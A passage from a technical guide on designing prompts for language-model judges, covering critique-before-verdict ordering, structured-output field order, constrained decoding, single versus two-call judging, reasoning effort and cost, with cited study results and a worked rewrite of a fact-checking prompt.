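Chen and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings, so the higher scores may not be more accurate. But every set contained at least one known problem, so an average of 3 looks rather lenient. The effect of order was smaller when they removed five special rules from the prompt, such as one that gave the number of issues more weight than their impact. Perhaps a critique affects the score more when the judge has specific rules to apply.

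Putting the critique first doesn't always help. In the study of medical and scientific answers described earlier, judges often did better when they gave the verdict first. The case for critique first is strongest when the judge has to work something out, as with a proof, and can write a sound critique.

It's easy to get the order wrong. A prompt in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) asks the judge to briefly justify each score. But it requires one block with all the scores, followed by a second with the explanations, so the judge has to give every score before explaining any.

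### Field order in structured output

The same mistake is common in JSON, because a model writes the fields one after another. These two formats contain the same information:

```
{"verdict": "...", "critique": "..."}
{"critique": "...", "verdict": "..."}
```

Asking for the verdict before the explanation produces a direct verdict unless the model has a thinking block, whereas asking for the explanation first makes the model write a critique before it decides. The better of two sample prompts in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) does both. It puts the analysis of each response before the scores and the winner, then adds a "reasoning" field after the winner, which is too late to affect the choice.

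*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear case of field order preventing reasoning. Models were given Last Letter, a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of several words. In JSON mode, an API setting that guarantees valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason in every reply, so it answered without reasoning first. It scored far lower than when the prompt merely asked for JSON.

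JSON mode guarantees the syntax but not the order of the fields. A newer OpenAI setting makes the reply follow a schema, which is a definition of the fields the reply must contain. Tam and colleagues tested both settings on GPT-4o-mini:

| Task | Plain text | JSON mode | JSON with a schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 94.6% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
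| Last Letter | 83.1% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The schema recovered most or all of the loss. Field order may be the reason, but they don't report the order for this model.

JSON mode did better on classification tasks. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, it greatly improved accuracy on a medical test with 49 possible diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevented some errors. A judge's verdict is also a label, so a strict format may suit simple judgments, such as whether a reply is in French. But checking a proof requires reasoning, even though the output is a label.

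In *Say What You Mean*, a reply from .txt, which sells structured-output software, Kurt objected that the comparison was unfair. The JSON-mode prompt Kurt examined told the model only that it "must use the tool", without mentioning JSON or naming the fields. Kurt wrote a new prompt with a reasoning field before the answer field and an example in the same format. Llama-3-8B then scored 77% on Last Letter with the format enforced and 73% without. The original chart showed it below 10% in JSON mode. The four-point difference is six of the 150 questions, so it is weak evidence that enforcement helps, but the jump from under 10% shows how much the original result depended on the prompt.

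The two sides agree that the reasoning should come before the answer. They disagree about whether the format still does harm when the reasoning comes first, and two studies from 2026 help answer this.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic questions, using formats that put the reasoning before the answer. With thinking off, all six open-weight models did worse on average with a format than in plain text. The request for a format alone lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and software that blocked any invalid token lowered them by another 1.6. The formatted replies were usually shorter, by a median of 162 tokens, and answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed most.

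Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format. But when the software also enforced XML, GPT-5.4-nano's math accuracy fell by 59 points. Its output was in valid XML, but it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of working through the problem.

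A reasoning field can also stop a model from answering without reasoning. On the logic puzzles, 16% of OLMo 3.1 32B's plain-text replies were guesses with no reasoning, and a format with a required reasoning field stopped this. For the same reason, an XML format raised Nemotron 3 Nano's median reply length from 160 tokens to over 2,000 under one version of the prompt. These results are probably the closest published evidence that an output format can prevent verdicts without reasoning.

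The second study, *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), compared ways of getting structured output from GPT-4o-mini on hard mathematics problems. JSON mode scored nine points lower than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but the difference was not statistically significant. A prompt with detailed JSON instructions scored 26 points lower, at 34%. A forced function call scored only 10%, because the model wrote nothing before the call's arguments. Forced tool calls also prevent thinking on Claude, as the previous section explained. If a judge has to use one, the tool should have a critique field before the verdict field.

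### Critique by step or by criterion

A worked solution is divided into steps, and having the judge critique each one makes it harder to skip the step with the error. Essays and conversational answers have no such steps, so criteria work better for them. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* contrasts a prompt that ends "Just say A or B" with one that lists accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness and asks for a brief justification of each score. The template in *Reward Reasoning Model* is more precise, defining what counts as fully, partly or barely following the instructions and illustrating this with a response that gives one example when the question asked for three.

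It is best to include only criteria that should affect the verdict. Otherwise, a judge can criticize an answer's style when only its accuracy matters. Judges in the study of medical and scientific answers were also usually less accurate when they had to assess all the criteria in one call.

For solutions with steps, Khalifa and colleagues compared three judging prompts on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench:

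- The single yes/no prompt asks for a critique of every step and then one verdict on the whole solution.
- The first-bad-step prompt asks for the index of the first wrong step and then a yes-or-no verdict.
- The every-step prompt asks for a critique of each step and a boxed label, "correct" or "incorrect", after each critique. It tells the judge to stop after the first incorrect step.

All three involve examining the solution, so the comparison shows how the required structure affects the result, not whether a critique helps. The figures in brackets show the percentage of outputs that were invalid.

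| Prompt | QwQ-32B-Preview, OlympiadBench F1 | QwQ-32B-Preview, Omni-MATH F1 | R1-Qwen-14B, OlympiadBench F1 | R1-Qwen-14B, Omni-MATH F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single yes/no | 50.6 (7.9%) | 55.5 (3.2%) | 72.8 (13.3%) | 67.8 (18.6%) |
| First bad step | 65.4 (18.3%) | 69.0 (16.8%) | 77.7 (17.0%) | 76.6 (17.9%) |
| Every step | 40.1 (6.4%) | 36.6 (9.2%) | 73.3 (14.6%) | 71.4 (14.7%) |

Another table in the paper puts QwQ-32B-Preview's invalid rate on Omni-MATH with the yes/no prompt at 10.9% instead of 3.2%.

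These F1 scores are almost certainly not ProcessBench F1. Khalifa and colleagues don't define the measure, but they report that random guessing scores 39.1 on OlympiadBench and 32.7 on Omni-MATH. About 34% of the OlympiadBench solutions and 24% of the Omni-MATH solutions are correct. If F1 is the usual harmonic mean of precision and recall for identifying correct solutions, a coin flip between yes and no would score about 40 and 33, close to the reported scores. Under the ProcessBench formula, it would score 50 on both. The paper's introduction mentions "macro F1", an average over the two classes, but that would give about 49 and 46.

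So a judge in this comparison probably gets credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if it identifies the wrong step as the error, and the scores can't be compared with the earlier ProcessBench scores. What counts as a good score also changes, because a judge that approved everything would get 50.6 on OlympiadBench, the same score QwQ-32B-Preview got with the yes/no prompt. The match is probably a coincidence, since approving everything would give only 38.8 on Omni-MATH, where the model scored 55.5.

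Asking for the first bad step gave both models their best F1, 5 to 15 points higher than the yes/no prompt did, even though it produced the most invalid outputs in three of the four cases. Compared with the yes/no prompt, asking for a label on every step lowered QwQ-32B-Preview's F1 by 10 points on OlympiadBench and 19 on Omni-MATH, but slightly raised R1-Qwen-14B's. Requiring more structure can therefore lower accuracy, but not for every model.

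One possible reason is that each label is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will reject 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of correct ten-step solutions. The every-step prompt also doesn't call for an overall verdict, so the evaluator has to derive one from the labels. The paper doesn't explain how this was done.

The format can work for a model trained to use it. Khalifa and colleagues trained R1-Qwen-14B on 1,000 critiques that labeled every step, and its F1 rose to 87.3 and 85.7, with only 2.3% invalid outputs. For a model without such training, writing about each step in ordinary prose and giving a single verdict at the end may be easier.

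### Where the critique should stop

If the verdict is the location of the first error, the judge can save tokens by stopping when it finds one. Khalifa and colleagues also noticed that once their trained verifier marked a step incorrect, it became more likely to mark later steps incorrect.

The disadvantage is that a false alarm ends the critique. A judge that misreads step 2 never reaches step 5, where the solution explains what step 2 meant. To reduce this risk, the prompt can ask the judge to recheck a suspected error once before stopping. I know of no direct test of that instruction, but repeated rechecking can backfire. On 200 Omni-MATH problems, Khalifa and colleagues made an ordinary judge and a trained verifier continue reasoning with phrases like "Let me double check". The ordinary judge got worse beyond 16,000 tokens, while the trained verifier made better use of the extra length.

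When the prompt lists criteria, the judge should normally cover all of them and then stop, because a flaw in clarity doesn't show whether the text is accurate. If a single failure decides the verdict, the judge can stop at the first one.

The prompt should also specify whether the judge should solve the problem itself. In the JudgeBench comparison described earlier, judges did better when they first wrote their own answer, but some of Khalifa and colleagues' reasoning models started solving the problem and never returned a verdict. If the prompt requires a solution, it should also tell the judge to compare that solution with the work being judged.

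### A verdict that a program can find

Poor answer extraction can change a score as much as poor reasoning. Kurt used three methods to extract answers from the same recorded Llama-3-8B replies to the Last Letter task. Accuracy was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with a second language model, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns. The strict pattern missed answers with an extra space or hyphens between the letters.

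A fixed final line, such as "VERDICT: PASS", avoids most of this. The program should look for the whole line and read the last match, because the critique may mention a possible verdict before the judge decides. No label should contain another, because a program that searches for "correct" will also find it inside "incorrect". For numerical scores, a template in *Same Judgement, Different Scores* lists every allowed value and has the judge choose one.

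Software can also enforce the form of the verdict by blocking all other tokens, which is called constrained decoding. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this can't lower expected accuracy if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the right answer is among those allowed. For a one-token verdict, with x as the prompt, c as the critique and v* as the right verdict, the result is

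accuracy with the constraint = p(v* | x, c) ÷ Z

Z is the total probability the model assigned to the allowed verdicts. Suppose it assigned 0.60 to the right label, 0.30 to the wrong one and 0.10 to other text. Z is then 0.90, and the constraint raises the right label to 0.67 and the wrong label to 0.33, because the probability of invalid outputs is split between them.

The proof assumes that the critique, c, is already written, so it supports constraining the verdict but not preventing the critique. If the judge can output only a label, c is empty and the verdict is direct. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, after which the software enforces the format. This allows a critique and a constrained verdict in one call.

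Khalifa and colleagues used a similar method with their trained verifier. After the verifier wrote a critique of up to 8,192 tokens, the software added "Is the solution correct?" and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This gives a verdict even when the critique reaches the limit, though the verdict may then be based on an unfinished check.

A valid format doesn't show that the verdict is right. In *The Format Tax*, enforcing the format on open-weight models raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns especially about models with fewer than three billion parameters, which may give a wrong answer in a valid format.

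### One call or two

An evaluator can ask for only a critique in one call, then include that critique in the conversation and ask for a short verdict in a second call.

In the two-turn version of *Justified or Just Convincing?*, the judge reasons first, and a second message then asks it to reply "with only a SINGLE Yes or No" based on its reasoning. In a one-call prompt, that wording would cause the judge to give a verdict without reasoning, but it is harmless here because the reasoning is already in the conversation.

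The gains reported earlier are averages, and the three judges differed a lot. The table shows each judge's accuracy on the same 40 items, first with an immediate verdict and then with reasoning.

| Judge | Answer only | Answer with its working |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.5% → 90.0% | 79.5% → 92.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52.5% → 87.5% | 87.5% → 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 65.0% → 77.5% | 87.5% → 87.5% |

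With the working visible, GPT-4.1-mini gained two items and Gemini gained none. Claude's 79.5% corresponds to 31 out of 39, so one of its immediate replies probably had no usable verdict. The appendix shows the two-message prompt only for the answer-only setting, so it is unclear exactly how the judges reasoned in the right-hand column.

The study did not test a judge that writes its critique and verdict in one reply, so the gains may come entirely from reasoning first rather than from the second call.

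Lee and colleagues come closer to testing the split itself, using a two-call version that answered in plain text and then converted the answer to the required format. It did significantly better than a single call in that format in 42 of 72 comparisons on open-weight models, and worse in only 2. But on mathematics and logic, it was usually only a point or two better than a single plain-text answer with no required format. Tam and colleagues likewise found almost no difference between plain text and the two-call method. The benefit seems to come from letting the model reason in plain text, which a single call can also do if the response ends with a simple verdict line.

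Turning thinking on also recovered most of the loss in Lee and colleagues' tests. Results were significantly better with thinking in 43 of the 72 comparisons and worse in 11, mostly on the logic puzzles. The length of the thinking depended mainly on the question. Lengths with and without a format were strongly correlated (r = 0.72), and at most 3% of the sentences mentioned formatting, so asking for a format didn't seem to stop these models from thinking. But the formats included a reasoning field, so the result may not hold for "output only" prompts or for models that choose whether to think.

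With two calls, the evaluator can check for a critique before asking for the verdict, and can still ask for a verdict if the critique ran out of tokens. The second call can also use strict JSON without affecting the critique. Nguyen and colleagues' *Constrained Decoding* tested this on Last Letter with six Qwen models, using a larger model to extract the answers. Enforcing the format in the second call raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 points. For four of the six models, accuracy was also at least 12 points higher than with reasoning inside JSON in one call.

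The number of extra input tokens in the two-call method depends on the length of the work being judged. In an invented case with a 1,500-token prompt, a 400-token critique and a 20-token request for the verdict, one call has 1,500 input tokens and two calls have 1,500 + 1,920 = 3,420. Output hardly changes, because the second reply is one word. Latency increases, and a separate extraction model may misread the critique. With a reasoning model, the evaluator should check whether the provider keeps the first call's thinking in the conversation. If it doesn't, the verdict in the second call depends only on the visible critique.

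Adding still more calls may help only slightly. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectRM*, trained a judge to write an analysis before stating its preference. They then had it produce eight analyses, compare the most confident one with each of the other seven, and take a vote. This raised average accuracy by 1.2 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger, but required 15 generations per item instead of one.

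For most evaluations, one call with a plain-text critique and a fixed last line is a good default. Two calls make more sense when the verdict must be in JSON and the judge is an open-weight model without thinking, or when critiques often reach the token limit.

### A worked rewrite

Here is an invented prompt for grading factual answers. It has several of the faults described so far.

```
You are an expert fact-checker. Check the answer and output only
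CORRECT or INCORRECT.

Question: {question}
Reference answer: {reference}
Answer: {answer}

Example output: CORRECT
```

Suppose the question is who walked on the Moon during Apollo 11, and the reference answer is "Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin". The answer to be graded is "Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin and Michael Collins walked on the Moon in July 1969." This is wrong because Collins stayed in orbit, but a judge that answers at once could easily approve it, since most of it is right and all three men were on the mission.

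This version asks for the critique first:

```
Write a critique of the answer below, then give a verdict.

Question: {question}
Reference answer: {reference}
Answer to check: {answer}

Critique:
Go through the factual claims in the answer in order. Compare each one
with the reference answer and explain whether they agree. If the reference
does not cover a claim, say so and use your own knowledge. Also check
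whether the answer responds to the question.

If a claim seems false, check it once more. If it is still false, end the
critique there. Otherwise, continue to the last claim.

The answer fails if it makes a false claim or does not answer the question. Otherwise it passes. Different wording is not an error, and neither is leaving out detail that the question did not ask for.

After the critique, write one last line in exactly one of these forms:
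VERDICT: PASS
VERDICT: FAIL
```

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| The critique is a task of its own | "Check the answer and output only" merged the checking with the label |
| "Output only" is gone, and the exact form applies only to the last line | The judge has room to write before it decides |
| The judge goes through the answer claim by claim | It has to consider Collins separately from the two correct names |
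| The judge explains each claim in prose, without a label | Labels on every step lowered QwQ-32B-Preview's F1 |
| The judge rechecks a false claim once and then stops | One false claim settles the verdict, and the recheck may catch a false alarm |
| The prompt defines passing and failing | The reference doesn't mention July 1969, and without a rule the judge might count that as an error |
| PASS and FAIL replace CORRECT and INCORRECT | Neither label contains the other |
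| The bare example is gone | It showed a reply with no critique, and it might also have encouraged approval |

If the judge needs examples, there should be one for each verdict, and each should include a full critique and resemble the real items. Kurt noticed that the example in Tam and colleagues' Last Letter test had two names while every question had four, and corrected this before rerunning the test.

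In a JSON version, the required fields would be "critique" and then "verdict", in that order. In a two-call version, the first message would end after the rules for deciding, with an instruction not to give a verdict yet, and the second would ask for one of the two verdict lines. In either version, the token limit has to leave room for the critique, so a limit set for the old one-word reply would be too low.

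The new prompt could still make the judge more lenient or more severe, as the DeepCritic rewrite may have done. A trial on a few hundred human-labeled answers would show this if the evaluator reports accuracy separately for right and wrong answers.

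## When critique improves a verdict, and when it does not

A judge that examines the work before giving a verdict uses more tokens and takes longer, so an evaluator needs to know how much this improves accuracy. The best evidence comes from experiments that run the same judge, or two closely related ones, with and without reasoning.

### Small Qwen3 judges with thinking on and off

In September 2025, Jayarao and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is better. Each model judged every pair in both orders, using the same prompt with thinking off and on. The table shows percent accuracy with thinking off, then on. The Reasoning part covers mathematics and code.

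| Parameters | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 | 51.9 → 62.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 67.6 → 77.9 |
| 4 billion | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 | 79.1 → 89.7 |

Thinking added about ten points on average at every model size, but the gain varied widely by task. It was 19 to 21 points on mathematics and code and at most 3.5 on safety. The smallest model stayed below the 50% expected from random guessing on Chat Hard and Safety, so thinking didn't make it a usable judge for those tasks.

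For the largest model, thinking used 1.8 times as much computation on average, and 2.5 times as much on the Reasoning part. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt was less efficient, adding 4.5 points with about eight times the computation. A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 6.2 points with 1.4 times the computation, though that figure almost certainly excludes the computation used to write the reference.

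On safety, a rubric beat thinking for the two larger models. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 95.3% with a rubric and no thinking, compared with 87.7% with thinking and no rubric. The rubric described what a proper refusal contains and penalized refusing harmless requests. The judge probably lacked a policy to apply, and more reasoning can't supply one. The main results don't include thinking combined with a rubric, which might do better than either alone.

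Thinking also made the largest model's verdicts steadier. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, its consistency was 91.3% with thinking and 83.4% without. When they padded the worse answer with extra text, the figures were 83.5% and 73.9%.

### Four matched pairs, and the biases that remain

*Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares four pairs of larger models, each with a non-reasoning model and a reasoning model from the same base or series. The developers trained the two models in each pair differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

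| Pair | RewardBench | JudgeBench | LLMBar | BiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 89.7 → 91.2 | 84.2 → 80.5 | 76.5 → 79.0 | 81.3 → 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 89.3 → 91.1 | 60.4 → 79.8 | 67.7 → 79.3 | 82.5 → 67.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, Instruct → Thinking | 89.9 → 92.0 | 74.0 → 83.9 | 59.3 → 83.1 | 81.3 → 77.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Instruct → Thinking | 89.0 → 92.9 | 79.5 → 82.4 | 64.6 → 77.6 | 80.0 → 75.0 |

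The reasoning models did better in every pair on RewardBench and LLMBar, and in three of the four pairs on JudgeBench. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, and Huang and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to invent facts on knowledge questions.

BiasBench tests whether superficial qualities, such as length or concrete detail, mislead the judge. All four reasoning models did worse on it. They often work through a set of criteria, so an answer written to look good on those criteria can score higher than it should. In LLMBar, the worse answers fail to follow the instruction, which a reasoning judge tends to recheck. This difference may be why reasoning helped on LLMBar and hurt on BiasBench.

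The size of the bias problem in newer models is uncertain. Every BiasBench score in the table is a rounded multiple of 1.25 points, which fits a test of 80 items. If so, scores fell by 12 and 13 items for the two older pairs, but by only three and four for the two Qwen3 pairs. The padding test on the small Qwen3 model also gave the opposite result, although it measured consistency and used different items.

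The same study tested a simple remedy called PlanJudge, in which the judge gets or writes a plan that separates the main criteria from secondary ones, and then follows it. The best version combined the researchers' plans for different types of problem with a plan written by the judge. It raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on BiasBench from 65.0% to 97.5% and QwQ-32B's from 67.5% to 95.0%, and RewardBench accuracy also rose slightly. When the judges used only their own plans, DeepSeek-R1 reached 81.3% on BiasBench and QwQ-32B reached 83.8%. These lower figures are a safer guide to what an evaluator can expect on new material, because the researchers may have written their plans with the known biases in mind.

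### Which items need reasoning

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench and two versions of RewardBench, with thinking switched on and off. Relative to its cost, thinking again helped most in mathematics and code, while judgments about safety and knowledge improved little and sometimes got worse.

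In the examples, thinking helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps or weigh several requirements against each other. It was redundant when the better answer was obvious, as with many short factual questions. It made verdicts worse when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

Thinking used more tokens, and how many more depended on the dataset. With thinking, the 4-billion-parameter model used 3.4 times as many tokens on a set of safety data, 4.7 times as many on a set built to expose biases, and 11.2 times as many on Magpie Ultra, a broader set. These ratios are much higher than those of Jayarao and colleagues, perhaps because they measured total computation, which includes reading the prompt, and reading the prompt takes the same amount in both modes.

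For someone paying by the token, reasoning adds proportionally less to the cost of a verdict when the prompt is long. In an invented example, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, a direct verdict takes 10 tokens, and reasoning adds 1,000. Reasoning then multiplies the cost of a verdict by 4.2 with a 1,500-token prompt and by 1.5 with a 10,000-token prompt, although a judge would probably need to reason for longer about the longer prompt.

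If reasoning helps on some items and hurts on others, a program that picks the right mode for each item could be more accurate than using either mode for every item. Here is an invented set of 1,000 items, each judged once with reasoning and once without.

| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| Both modes right | 700 |
| Only the reasoning mode right | 130 |
| Only the direct mode right | 50 |
| Both modes wrong | 120 |

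The direct mode scores 75% and the reasoning mode 83%. A perfect router, which uses reasoning only for the 130 items that need it, would score 88%. If reasoning costs five times as much as a direct verdict, the router would cost 1.52 times as much per item, on average, as the direct mode.

Real routers have to guess. Zhang and colleagues trained one, called RACER, that sees a numerical summary of the question and both answers and decides whether to turn thinking on. Its basic objective is

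maximize E[correct] subject to E[cost] ≤ C

where C is the budget, counted in multiples of the cost of a direct verdict. The items to be judged may differ from the training data, so RACER optimizes for the worst case among all distributions close to the training data. In practice, the training gives extra weight to items the judge gets wrong and to items that turn out expensive.

On material similar to its training data, the router did at least as well as reasoning every time, with about half the computation. On the three benchmarks, with a budget of 4, it beat the best of three existing routers by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Raising the budget soon stopped helping. In one test with the 4-billion-parameter judge, accuracy rose from 85.5% with a budget of 2 to 86.7% with a budget of 3, and was no higher with a budget of 4.

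Training the router took 40,000 labeled pairs, each judged in both modes. That much labeling makes sense for a company that judges millions of items, but a smaller evaluation could get some of the benefit by turning thinking on for mathematics and code and testing whether other categories need it.

The possible gain from choosing between modes shrank as the judges got larger, because the larger ones were already more accurate without thinking. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports a similar pattern. When its judges had to give the verdict directly, their consistency generally fell. On the harder comparisons, though, top models such as DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved, while weaker ones such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent. This test measured whether a judge's verdicts agree with each other, so it doesn't show that the top models were right.

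### More effort on 2026 models

With current models, the choice is often between two levels of reasoning effort. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026), judges graded 200 proofs of Olympiad problems and had a correct proof for comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision on 84.0% of the proofs at both its default setting and high reasoning, but high reasoning raised the cost from $7.07 to $28.61. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B did much better with more effort. At its highest level, it agreed on 87.5% of the proofs for $0.32, while Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 85.5% for $32.45.

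That 87.5% was the best of four runs, which averaged 85.1%. A judge that gave every proof a failing grade would have scored 71.5%. Having the correct proof probably reduced how much reasoning the judge had to do. Grayzel cites another study in which cheap judges without a reference trailed the leading models by about 10%.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) used three sizes of GPT-5.6 to judge records of AI agents operating a computer. More reasoning effort generally helped, and a small model at high effort often beat a larger one at low effort for less money. But some judges did better with no reasoning than with a little. One suggested cause, plausible but untested, is that a small allowance cuts the reasoning short. More effort made the two larger models worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, because they became too optimistic.

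An evaluator comparing only "none" with "low" could therefore conclude that reasoning doesn't help, when "high" would have helped a lot. It is better to include a high setting in the first trial.

### A critic trained without critiques

*Critic-CoT* changed how the model was trained, whereas the comparisons above change how a finished model runs. It trained one version of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to write a critique of each step before labeling it, and a second version to output only the labels, such as "Step 1 is correct. Step 2 is incorrect."

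Accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.5% on GSM8K and from 72.2% to 63.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. A third version, which gave a single label for the whole solution, scored 88.0% on GSM8K and 63.0% on MATH500.

The critics apparently judged different solutions, so these figures aren't a clean measure of what critique adds. The published precision and recall fit the accuracies almost exactly if each critic judged solutions written by its own model, and the models weren't equally good at solving problems. The table adds what each critic would have scored by approving every solution. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

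| Critic | Accuracy | Accuracy if it approved everything | Wrong solutions caught | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, critiques | 92.3% | 91.7% | 58.2% | about 5% |
| GSM8K, step labels only | 89.5% | 88.0% | 22.8% | about 1% |
| MATH500, critiques | 72.2% | 57.6% | 73.7% | about 28% |
| MATH500, step labels only | 63.8% | 50.4% | 35.9% | about 9% |

Most of the difference in accuracy therefore comes from the solutions. On GSM8K, the critic that wrote critiques was only 0.6 points more accurate than approving every solution would have been, and the critic that wrote none was 1.5 points more accurate.

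Writing critiques greatly changed the kind of mistakes the critic made. The critic that wrote them caught more than twice as many wrong solutions, but it also rejected more correct ones. It is clearly better for finding errors. But at these rates, if both critics had judged the same MATH500 solutions and fewer than about a third had been wrong, the one that wrote no critiques would have been more accurate.

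The DeepCritic rewrite moved most critics the other way, so critique doesn't push all judges in one direction.

### The uncertainty that a critique can discard

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (March 2025) has the best argument against having a judge reason before it scores. A judge that scores answers from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to every score, but most evaluations keep only the most probable one. Suppose a judge assigns answer A a 50% chance of a 6, 40% of a 7 and 10% of an 8, and answer B a 50% chance of a 6, 40% of a 5 and 10% of a 4. The most probable score is 6 for both, but the mean is 6.6 for A and 5.4 for B, so the judge rates A higher.

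The researchers found that a brief explanation before the score narrowed this distribution in every setting they measured. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers one at a time, the explanation reduced the average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The law of total variance shows what can get lost. With x as the prompt, c as the critique and v as the score,

Var(v | x) = E[Var(v | x, c)] + Var(E[v | x, c])

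The left side is the spread of scores over all the critiques the judge might write. The first term on the right is the average spread that remains once the judge has written a critique. The second is how much the mean score varies between critiques. An evaluator who samples only one critique can't measure the second term, so a judge that might have argued either way appears confident. Sampling several critiques and averaging their scores would recover it, but would take several times the compute.

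When the evaluator used the mean score, judges were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. On RewardBench, omitting the explanation raised accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 87.4% to 88.0% for GPT-4o. When the evaluator used only the most probable score, Llama gained less from omitting the explanation, and GPT-4o was slightly more accurate with it.

Small models still needed the explanation when choosing the better of two answers instead of scoring each. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter judge Prometheus 2 fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences. Guessing would give about 50%, so the lower result suggests some systematic fault.

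None of these judges has a thinking mode, and their explanations were brief, so the finding may not apply to a model that checks a proof for 3,000 tokens. The loss of uncertainty probably applies to such a model too, since Khalifa and colleagues warn that the probabilities from their trained verifier, which reasons at length, tend to cluster near 0 and 1. The method also needs token probabilities, which not every commercial service returns.

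### Critiques that repeat the solution

A critique written before the verdict can cover every step and still add nothing. Yang and colleagues found that existing critics often repeated the solution's reasoning and agreed with it. Even the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which they used to generate training data, tended to check a step by following its logic and redoing similar calculations. A judge that works this way will usually repeat a conceptual mistake instead of detecting it.

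In the solutions the team kept, the model's first critique misjudged 14% of flawed steps (565 of 4,100) and 3% of correct ones (738 of 23,706). The true error rates were probably higher, because the team kept only solutions on which a second round of critique judged every step correctly.

Weak critiques can also make the revised work worse. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct revised its answers to MATH500 problems using its own critiques, its accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. The revisions changed 0.8% of the answers from wrong to right and 2.6% from right to wrong.

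A judge can even identify a problem and still approve the work. Khalifa and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B critiques a geometry proof. The critique describes one step as "a bit hand-wavy" and raises doubts about several others, but then concludes that the answer is right anyway and incorrectly approves the proof "with some reservations".

### Solving the problem instead of judging the solution

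Reasoning models spend much of their training solving problems, and many fall back on solving the problem when asked to judge a solution. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a test that this strategy fails. They damaged the reasoning in correct solutions to mathematics problems but kept the right final answer. They removed a step, shuffled the order, deleted a premise from the problem, or replaced the argument with a circular one. The judge graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

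The nine models tested each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and correctly graded at least 90.5% of solutions whose reasoning and answer were both right or both wrong. On the damaged solutions, OpenAI's o1 was right only 25.2% of the time and GPT-5 51.6%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 83.4%.

In one item, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution has no equation and justifies its answer of 20 trucks with an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. In its assessment, the model credited the solution with setting up an equation and dismissed the invented principle as unnecessary wording.

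This happened even though the models used more tokens on these solutions than on solving the problems. In open-weight models, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one, which flipped the verdict in a substantial share of cases. That is good evidence that a correct final answer causes some of the approvals.

In the same study, 195 people were given only grade-school problems. They solved 80.8% of the problems and graded 74.5% of the damaged solutions correctly. Their grading was close to chance on solutions with a missing step, and many of the models also graded these poorly. Graders can reasonably disagree about whether a skipped step is an error, so part of the gap may come from how errors are defined.

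Having a judge solve the problem first helped in the JudgeBench comparison described earlier, where the judge mainly had to find out which answer was correct. But if the evaluator cares about the steps, a judge that has already reached the same answer may stop looking for errors.

### Loops and overlong reasoning

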